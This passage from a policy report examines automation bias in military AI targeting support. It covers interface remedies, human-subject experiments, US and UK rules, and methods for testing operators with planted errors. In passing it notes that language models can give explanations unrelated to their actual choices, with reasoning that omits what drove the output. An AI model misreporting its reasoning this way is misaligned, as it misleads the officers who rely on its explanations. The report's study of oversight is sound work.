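Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but *AI Watchdog* reports that showing the complete solution worked better.

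Deciding first also protects people less than one might expect, because many experiments with high error rates already included it. Holbrook and colleagues' participants identified each target before receiving the robot's answer, and they still changed their own in most disagreements. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people chose the better of two meals for someone with diabetes and then saw an AI's choice. They were about as likely to switch when the AI was wrong as when it was right, abandoning 46% of their right answers and correcting 42% of their wrong ones.

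Having officers answer before they see the AI's label at least records any disagreement between them and the AI. Without that record, nobody can tell whether an officer recognised a launcher independently or found it in the picture after seeing the label.

### Questions that make people examine the advice

An interface can show questions about the AI's recommendation instead of arguments for it. In the meal experiment, six groups of 18 people each got a different kind of extra help. The paper reports that questions made people significantly more likely to follow right suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones, while written explanations made little difference. But it later says that questions made reliance worse and accuracy better, although its own test showed no significant gain in accuracy. Some of the ratings for questions and for a chart of past performance are also swapped between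 the text and the tables. These inconsistencies make the experiment poor evidence that questions reduce misplaced trust.

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Valdemar Danry and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence. Its 204 participants judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. They recognised flawed statements better when an AI asked them questions than when it gave them explanations. But the AI was always right, so the study can't show whether questions help people catch an AI's mistakes.

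Which question the reviewer is asked probably matters a lot. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) is the test closest to staff work. In it, 214 people reviewed a language model's plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to name an assumption behind a step, and another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "proceed".

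People who named assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the "what if" question missed the most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the group that just clicked. Naming assumptions didn't make people significantly more likely to reject sound plans.

The difference may arise because a person can describe what happens if a bridge collapses without asking whether the plan should use that bridge. Asking what the plan assumes about the bridge comes closer to finding the mistake. The screen also helped participants by listing possible assumptions to choose from. A language model had written these, and a model that misunderstood the task could leave out the assumption that matters.

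### Assistance that adapts to the user's trust

A warning is most useful to someone who trusts a system too much, while someone who trusts it too little may need reasons to consider its advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested assistants that respond differently to these two kinds of user in *Adjust for Trust*. In each of 30 problems, participants decided alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and decided again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

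These trust ratings predicted whether people accepted the AI's next answer. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore had the assistant give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5 and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8.

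The test of the full scheme used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to help people with school science questions. Each group had 30 people, and the figures cover only cases where a person had first disagreed with the AI.

| | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
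| Right decisions when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This result is better than a general fall in trust would produce, because accuracy also rose. Showing everyone the same arguments all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

A plain 10-second delay after the advice appeared also reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when their trust was high. A 10-second "AI is thinking" message for people with low trust did not help.

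The adaptive assistant needs information that a military system would rarely have. Participants rated their trust after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, their methods were poor at detecting when it was high or low. Participants also learned the right answer every time, but an officer reviewing strikes usually doesn't find out.

Adapting the display to each officer's trust is also open to objection in principle. Two officers reviewing the same target could see different evidence because one had been more trusting that morning. An armed force would find that hard to defend after a mistaken strike. It could avoid the problem by showing every officer the same arguments and varying only the delay.

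Researchers also haven't settled what to show a user who trusts a system too much. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that compares an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of its own reliability. They had designed it to respond to excessive trust with explanations, but in the six cases where someone corrected the answer instead, the gap between the two estimates narrowed every time. Six cases are very few, and the reliability estimate came from an observer's judgement.

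### Telling people what the system can't do

Statements of known limits take little effort to write, and people can read them before work starts. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested such statements in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) with 418 UK adults, who rated an AI's assessments of 15 pictures of skin lesions. One group learned beforehand that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's result. Other groups saw examples of high-confidence or low-confidence results, or no examples.

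The limits statement had an inconsistent effect on how much people trusted individual results and no clear effect on their trust in the system as a whole. The set of pictures people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched accuracy, compared with about 3% for what they had read beforehand.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of experience. The sets differed in how often the AI was right, so the gap between trust and accuracy would have varied between sets even if everyone had given the same trust rating. The pictures explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introductions explained 5.4%.

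The participants had little chance to use the warning because they couldn't tell whether someone had brightened a picture and never learned which results were wrong. The study also collected only trust ratings, so it doesn't show whether a limits statement would have changed whether they followed the advice, right or wrong.

As with hedges, a limits statement should be more useful if it names something the operator can check, such as "not tested on vehicles under camouflage nets". Tobias Rieger and colleagues reported a more encouraging result with such an approach in their 2025 paper, *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*.

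### Showing the plan, the reasoning and the forecast

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014 that a system should show its operator its current plan, the reasoning behind the plan, and the predicted outcome, including how uncertain that prediction is. They called this three-layer approach situation awareness-based agent transparency.

Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the layers in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants played the operator of a group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software proposed a preferred plan and a backup. Each participant did eight missions with the plan alone, eight with the reasoning added, and eight with the forecast added as well. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because the software had not accounted for something,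 such as the commander's intent.

With more layers, participants accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones. Their trust also rose, with no increase in workload or response time. Few remedies have done this well on every measure.

The participants could use the software's reasoning because they could compare it with what the commander wanted. If the software chose a vehicle for its speed and the commander wanted a quiet approach, the mismatch was visible on the screen. People in the hiring experiment also had extra information, but reading the AI's reasoning made them use that information less. Conflicts were probably easier to see in the planning software because it showed a few factors beside the plan, while the hiring AI gave its reasoning as prose about the candidate.

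The experiment's results are optimistic for current systems, for two reasons. The plan was wrong more than a third of the time, which gave participants good reason to check it. The researchers also wrote the software's explanations, while a language model can generate explanations that have little to do with its choice.

### Training and practice with errors

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues compared instructions for people flying a simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong directives, but not how often they missed a problem because no alert appeared. Pairs did no better than people alone, which suggests that adding a second operator may not be the safeguard some armed forces expect.

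Practice with a decision aid that sometimes fails can teach people to check its advice. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to manage faults in a simulated industrial process with a diagnostic aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice. The training took time, and each check took extra seconds. With so few people, the experiment is stronger evidence about checking than about how many wrong diagnoses the checking would prevent.

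Feedback may be what makes practice useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. MIT Sloan adds that combinations did better at creating content, which suggests that a staff officer may gain more from AI when drafting a plan than when approving a target.

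Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same results in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition. The table shows the average difference, in standard deviations, between the human–AI combination and the better of the two alone.

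| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Results where the AI gave explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results. Explanations with feedback seemed to help, but that estimate rests on 24 results, and its likely range (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. No study tested feedback by giving it to some people and not others, so something else about the studies with feedback may explain the difference.

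These averages don't measure how often the combination won. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, −0.31 means the combination would do better in roughly 41 of 100 comparisons, and 0.30 means roughly 58.

As AI improves, the system alone will be better on average at more military tasks, and in those tasks a human reviewer can be expected to lower the average score. The reviewer can still be useful. A mislabelled truck and a mislabelled school each count as one error in that average, but catching the school may make up for wrongly rejecting several good recommendations. A reviewer may also know something the system doesn't, as Mercado and colleagues' participants did.

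### Decisions in seconds and plans over hours

A delay that is trivial in planning can be too long for air defence. Like any check, a delay also takes more time per error caught as systems become more accurate. If a 15-second delay makes people 14 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice, as the adaptive assistant did for people with high trust, preventing one error takes about 18 minutes of total delay with a 90% accurate system and about three hours with a 99% accurate one. An armed force might accept three hours of delay to avoid bombing a school, but not to avoid misfiling a fuel request.

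| Remedy | Extra time at the decision | Decisions in seconds | Planning over hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with planted errors | Only the extra checking | Suitable | Suitable |
| Plan, reasoning and forecast | None in the vehicle experiment | Only as a symbol or short line | Suitable |
| Stated limits | None if read beforehand | Suitable if the screen flags when a limit applies | Suitable |
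| Deciding first | Time for an unaided decision | Rarely possible | Suitable |
| Forced delay | 10 to 30 seconds | Unsuitable | For high-risk items |
| Questions about assumptions | Probably a minute or more | Unsuitable | Suitable |
| Adapting to trust | 10 to 15 seconds, plus a trust rating | Unsuitable | Only with regular feedback |

The judgements about suitability in this table are inferences, since no experiment compared these remedies at both speeds.

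Most of what helps a radar crew has to be done before a contact appears. Crews can practise on contacts that the system has misidentified, and designers can make the screen show directly whether a contact is climbing or descending. If a missile leaves no time to check, asking a person to confirm the system's choice adds little. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, point out that human supervision can make rapid decisions worse. In such cases, people's judgement matters more earlier, when they choose the firing mode and decide which kinds of contact the system may engage.

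Planners have time for the slower remedies but seldom get the feedback they need to learn when to trust a plan. They can get some from exercises and some from comparing a real plan's checkable predictions, such as a convoy's fuel use, with what happened.

### Redesigning one screen

Suppose a reviewer has an hour to go through 50 proposed targets, and the first looks like this:

> **TARGET 1 OF 50: STRIKE RECOMMENDED**
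>
> Mobile missile launcher. Confidence 94%.
>
> Supported by satellite imagery, signals and local reporting. Sources: 1–6
>
> **Approve all** | Reject

The following changes each rest on a separate result. Nobody has tested them together, and their effects may not add up.

1. The reviewer first sees only the latest image and its date, and chooses "launcher", "other vehicle" or "can't tell". The system's label then appears. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing steps such as this cut the following of wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%.
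2. "Missile launcher" replaces "strike recommended", and the proposed strike moves to a later page. Wrong reports did less harm than wrong commands in the air defence and icing experiments.
3. The confidence score becomes a record, "right on 47 of 50 vehicles in open desert", with a limit the reviewer can check against the picture, "not tested in towns". The skin lesion study suggests that a limit people can't recognise does little.
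4. A picture of a known launcher at the same scale replaces the list of sources. In the maze experiment, people rejected more wrong advice when they could check it quickly.
5. The screen shows what the recommendation assumes about the surroundings and when someone last checked it. Mercado and colleagues' participants rejected more wrong plans when they could see the reasoning and the forecast. At Minab, the old classification of the school was the crucial error.
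6. If the reviewer and the system disagree, or the evidence is older than a set limit, the screen asks which assumption to check first and holds back the "approve" button for 10 seconds. Naming assumptions worked better than "what if" questions, and a 10-second wait helped people with high trust. Disagreement and old evidence are easier for software to detect than trust.
7. "Approve all" disappears, and a target that nobody has opened stays on hold. Otherwise a few very doubtful targets can pass because the list as a whole looks safe.
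8. In exercises, trainers add targets with known errors and show reviewers the answers afterwards. Bahner and colleagues' trainees checked more after meeting such failures, and feedback went with better results in the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues.

After the reviewer has chosen "other vehicle", the same target looks like this:

> **VEHICLE 1 OF 50**
>
> You: other vehicle. System: missile launcher.
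>
> Image from 08:40 today, next to a known launcher at the same scale.
>
> System's record: right on 47 of 50 vehicles in open desert. Not tested in towns. **This vehicle is in a town.**
>
> Assumes that the building beside it is empty. Last checked 14 months ago.
>
> Which would you check first? Vehicle | Building | Something else
>
> **Hold** | Reject | Approve (available in 10 seconds)

If an ordinary target takes 30 seconds on the new screen and a flagged one takes a minute, a list of 50 targets with 10 flagged takes 30 minutes. The old screen needed one click. The reviewer has an hour, which leaves time to request a new image of the building. If a commander wanted the list in 10 minutes, the reviewer could check at most 20 targets, and the other 30 would stay on hold.

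## Who sets the requirements for these interfaces, and how are they tested?

Few existing rules would stop a supplier from delivering the original version of that screen, with its "approve all" button. Defence ministries write most of the rules for military interfaces, and the most specific American rules cover weapons, not the software that recommends what to strike.

### What the rules require

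The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It sets three requirements for the interface of a partly or fully autonomous weapon. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions are theirs and which the system will take. It must also give clear feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display that met the first two requirements might have helped the Patriot commander who lost track of his batteries' firing mode.

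The screen with the "approve all" button would probably meet all three requirements, because anyone can see that 50 targets are waiting and what each button does. The requirements concern whether operators can operate the system, which can be easy even when its errors are hard to notice.

A targeting platform may not have to meet these requirements, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if its software identifies potential targets or points them out to an operator who makes the choice. A launcher whose own computer highlights a truck therefore falls under the directive. A separate platform that highlights the same truck and sends its position to the launcher apparently doesn't, although the officer looking at the screen faces the same decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support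 Systems* that policymakers have neglected such platforms because they assumed that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One of the memorandum's aims is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later, worried that a quick revision could shorten testing or limit operators' judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text.

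Congress may put some of the policy into law. A Senate committee's draft would require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to keep records of how they selected targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In mid-November the two houses still had to agree on a final defence act, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain.

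The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1472 Revision H* (2020), a 456-page standard for equipment that people operate, sets detailed criteria for screens and controls. A supplier has to follow it only if the contract includes it, and even then not every sentence is binding. An older department standard explains that "shall" marks a binding provision, while "should" and "may" do not.

A binding clause in MIL-STD-1472, the Department of Defense's *Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering*, requires that users have access to information about operating modes at all times, "either automatically or by request as needed". A screen that shows the mode only after a click would therefore comply. This is a weak safeguard, because people interpreting the probability phrases used in intelligence gained little from numerical ranges that they had to hover over or click to see.

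Buying compliant components doesn't guarantee that the finished interface complies either. Astro UXDS, a kit of ready-made screen components for space operations software, was audited against the information systems section of MIL-STD-1472. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022) notes that many of the items that didn't apply to the kit are the responsibility of the application's developers.

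A companion standard on the design process, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-46855A*, requires designers to analyse operators' tasks and workload, and to provide decision support so that people make fewer decisions under uncertainty or time stress. The clause on decision support treats it as a remedy for human error but doesn't address the errors it can cause.

British policy in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, applies to AI across the defence ministry, not only to weapons. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, the standard in version 1.1 (November 2024) is "appropriate human oversight". Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons in September 2025, and the American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment". None of these phrases includes a measure, so two officers could read the same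 one and disagree about whether a 20-second review of a target satisfies it.

Two international texts mention automation bias, and Kahn and colleagues quote both. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. A provisional text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The talks were due to report to a review conference in late 2026, so that wording may have changed. Neither passage mentions algorithm aversion, so an armed force could satisfy both by training operators to reject more of the AI's advice, whether or not it is correct.

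| Rule | Covers decision support? | Who has to follow it | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system | The Pentagon and its forces | January 2023, revision ordered in June 2026 |
| MIL-STD-1472 | Yes | Suppliers whose contracts include it | Revision H, September 2020 |
| JSP 936 | Yes | British defence staff, for the directive part; the rest is guidance | 1.1, November 2024 |
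| Political Declaration | Yes | Nobody; it is a political commitment | 2023 |
| UN text | Weapons only | Nobody; it is a draft | May 2025 |
| Senate defence bill | Military AI, though its exact reach is unsettled | The Pentagon, if it becomes law | Committee draft, June 2026 |

### Testing the operator and the system together

Testers evaluate a model alone by giving it inputs with known answers and counting how many it gets right. When they test the operator and system together, they record what people decide after seeing the system's output.

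Suppose testers are evaluating a targeting tool that is right 95% of the time. They recruit 24 officers from the units that will use it, because the supplier's own staff know the software too well and may know the work too little. The officers first use the tool for a few days to get used to how reliable it is. Each then reviews 100 recommendations in an exercise while answering messages and meeting the deadlines a headquarters would set. Five of the 100 recommendations are wrong, the same share as in real use.

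The planted errors should be ones the system has made, or close copies, because invented errors may be easier to spot. Some should be targets the system failed to flag, since an officer can't catch those by rejecting its advice. Nobody can say which option in a plan was best, so testers can plant an error that can be checked, such as relying on a bridge that is no longer standing.

Another group of officers should judge the same cases without the tool. Comparing the two groups shows how far the tool's errors pull people away from answers they would have reached by themselves. Testers could get similar information by having every officer answer before seeing the advice, but that is a cognitive forcing step, so the results might make a screen without that step look better than it is.

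The testers then calculate two rates:

wrong advice followed = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

right advice rejected = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

The choice of denominator matters, as the two sets of West Point figures show. Errors of omission need a count of their own.

Suppose the same model sits behind two screens, and testing gives these results (all invented), scaled to 1,000 recommendations:

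| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Users' average trust (out of 7) | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Wrong advice followed | 90% (45 cases) | 50% (25 cases) |
| Right advice rejected | 2% (19 cases) | 4% (38 cases) |
| Total errors | 64 | 63 |
| Total harm, if following wrong advice is four times as bad | 199 | 138 |

If nobody reviewed the recommendations, all 50 wrong ones would go through, for a total harm of 200. Officers using screen A prevent almost none of that harm, while those using screen B prevent nearly a third of it. Yet a test of the model would give the same result for both screens, screen A scores higher in a survey of trust, and the total number of errors is nearly the same with either screen.

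Twenty-four officers who each see five errors make 120 decisions about wrong advice. If those decisions were independent, the margin of error on a 50% rate would be about 9 percentage points. They aren't quite independent, because a careless officer tends to be careless every time. With *m* decisions per officer and a correlation of ρ between them, *n* decisions are worth only

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

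independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, the 120 decisions are worth 67, and the margin grows to 12 points. That is precise enough to separate screens A and B, if 24 officers test each, but not to separate two screens that differ by 5 points. A system that is right 99% of the time would need five times as many officers or hours to produce the same number of errors.

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to requiring such a test for the autonomous weapons that need senior approval. Before forces can use one, officials must verify that its interface and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. The directive also requires realistic operational testing more widely. But it doesn't specify planted errors or a pass mark, so a demonstration in which the system was right every time might be enough. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems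 work as expected in realistic conditions. Liang notes that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### What a trust questionnaire can show

Asking operators about their trust is much cheaper. Heather Wojton and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which helps the Pentagon evaluate its weapons tests, published the Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, in 2020. Users rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Four are about understanding, such as whether the user knows the system's limitations. The other five are about performance, such as whether the system behaves consistently and whether the user feels comfortable relying on its information.

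TOAST is more useful than a single question about trust because it scores understanding and performance separately. Operators who rate a system 6.5 for performance and 3 for understanding are relying on something they can't explain, which a commander would want to know before an operation. The questionnaire takes a couple of minutes, so testers can repeat it after an update to see whether opinions have changed.

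But TOAST measures how well people believe they understand a system. The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence might well have agreed that they knew its limitations. A short quiz would be a better check, because it can ask questions with right answers, such as "Does the system compare the dates of its sources?"

A TOAST score can't measure calibration by itself. A 6 out of 7 doesn't mean the user expects the system to be right 86% of the time, so testers can't compare it directly with the system's accuracy. One of the statements is that the system rarely surprises the user. An operator could agree because the system works well, or because the operator hasn't noticed its mistakes. Trust can also change without a change in reliance, as it did in the Canadian combat identification experiments, so a better score may not mean better decisions.

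### Qualifying people, certifying products and widening the rules

CSET proposes measures focused on the people and units that use decision support. Operators involved in lethal operations would take examinations to qualify for their role, and units would go through regular certification. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer to report mishaps, much as units already have safety officers, and commanders would decide when and where their forces may use a system.

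An examination can certify a unit on the version it uses, with its own staff and workload. Training with planted errors has also made people check more. But an examination can easily become a test of whether officers can recite the system's limits, so it would need to include wrong advice. The staff time is manageable if the scheme stays narrow. Examining 10,000 people for one day a year would take about 45 working years of staff time, while covering all of Maven's 100,000 users would take about 450.

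In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that suppliers demonstrate robustness, explainability and other qualities earlier, before they win a contract. Each system would come with a model card, a standard document listing its training data, its known weaknesses and the uses it is not certified for. ARI gives the example of Maven, whose developers had trained its image recognition on pictures from the Middle East, mainly Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the system was not useful for following refugees there, and the developers had to add images of Ukraine.

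A model card would have warned people about that gap if it had reached the analyst's screen instead of staying with the contract. Certification before a contract also comes too early to test the operators who will use the system, and the product may change afterwards. Maven's language model changed during 2026, so a card written for Claude would have described a component the system no longer used.

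ARI also wants a law guaranteeing people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon fires, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to grasp a situation and gain little after seven, citing a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a report on combat identification. Recognising that a car ahead is braking is much simpler than finding out that a building has become a school. The Patriot shootdowns are among ARI's main examples, but the law would probably exempt Patriot because it is a defensive system. The 20-second reviews that an officer described to +972 would meet the five-second minimum. ARI accepts that time is not enough without training, a suitable interface and a command culture that supports scrutiny.

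Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. They want a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI targeting, a careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and mandatory legal reviews of the software. They would also preserve the models' written reasoning so investigators can examine it. Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing until that framework is ready.

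Their case for closing the gap is strong, because the present boundary depends on which system the software runs in. Some of the remedies are weaker. "Careful review" is as hard to measure as "appropriate judgment", and requiring review of each target at each stage could lead to more quick approvals if the number of reviewers stays the same. Preserving a model's reasoning would help an inquiry, though that reasoning often omits factors that influenced the output.

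Even if the Pentagon extended the directive and classed Maven as semi-autonomous, the senior review would not apply, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it. The three interface requirements and the testing rules would apply. But the check that the interface has "been demonstrated" to support human judgement is part of the senior review, so the new text would have to require that check separately.

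Any extension of the directive also needs a limit, because a spreadsheet of fuel stocks and a chatbot that edits memos both support military decisions. CSIS would treat the software that links finding a target to striking it as a weapon system itself. Just Security recommends tightening the directive's definitions rather than a wholesale overhaul. A workable rule would cover any software that nominates, identifies or ranks targets, wherever it runs, and exclude tools like the spreadsheet and the chatbot.

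### Delay, updates and command culture

The most obvious objection to more testing is that people may die while a useful system awaits approval. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must also grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

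The objection is right about some systems. Suppose a test has a probability *q* of finding a serious flaw that would otherwise cost *h* lives a month for *t* months, and that it delays a system that would save *b* lives a month by *d* months. The test saves lives overall if

*q* × *h* × *t* > *b* × *d*.

If a test has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that would cause 10 deaths a month for a year, it would save 24 lives on average. If the system would save 5 lives a month, a three-month delay would lose 15, so testing first is better. If it would save 10 a month, the delay would lose 30, so testing first is worse. Approving limited use during the test shortens the delay, *d*, so interim approval is a sensible compromise for a weapon that protects a base from drones. It is harder to defend for software that proposes buildings to strike, because a flaw there can stay hidden much longer.

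Some Pentagon officials distrust certification on paper altogether. Under Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's programme for adopting autonomous and robotic systems, competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems forces buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Exercises are a good place to test operators with planted errors. Combat is a poor substitute because, although a force knows immediately how many targets it has hit, it may never learn how many it should have left alone.

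Frequent software updates are a harder problem, because a six-week test will always be out of date for a product that changes every two weeks. Directive 3000.09 already requires retesting after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, with automated tools where feasible. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a separate instruction, in force since 8 September, requires human review of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction also requires software teams to record which models and versions they used.

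Automated tests can confirm that a new version still recognises launchers, but not that officers still notice when it is wrong. A change that affects this, such as deleting "possible" from "possible launcher", may not look safety-critical to a programmer. An armed force could reserve the operator test for updates that alter the model, the wording of its advice, the order of a list or a default setting. At 30 seconds each, 100 recommendations take 50 minutes, so 24 officers who already use the system could repeat the test in about an hour once someone had prepared the cases.

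In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that the organisation around a system is the most difficult part of trust and arguably the most critical. They say more human oversight of the technology won't prevent misuse unless armed forces also change their headquarters, their training and how they develop commanders, who need to know enough about AI to challenge it.

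This fits much of what officials have described in Gaza and Iran, where orders and staffing set the pace. But Balis and O'Neill drew on existing literature and interviews, and did not compare the effects of culture and the screen. The test described above could do so if officers reviewed the same recommendations on the same screen, half under a commander who praises the number of targets cleared and half under one who praises the errors found. If the two halves caught very different shares of the planted errors, certifying the screen alone would be little help in predicting how safely a unit would use it.
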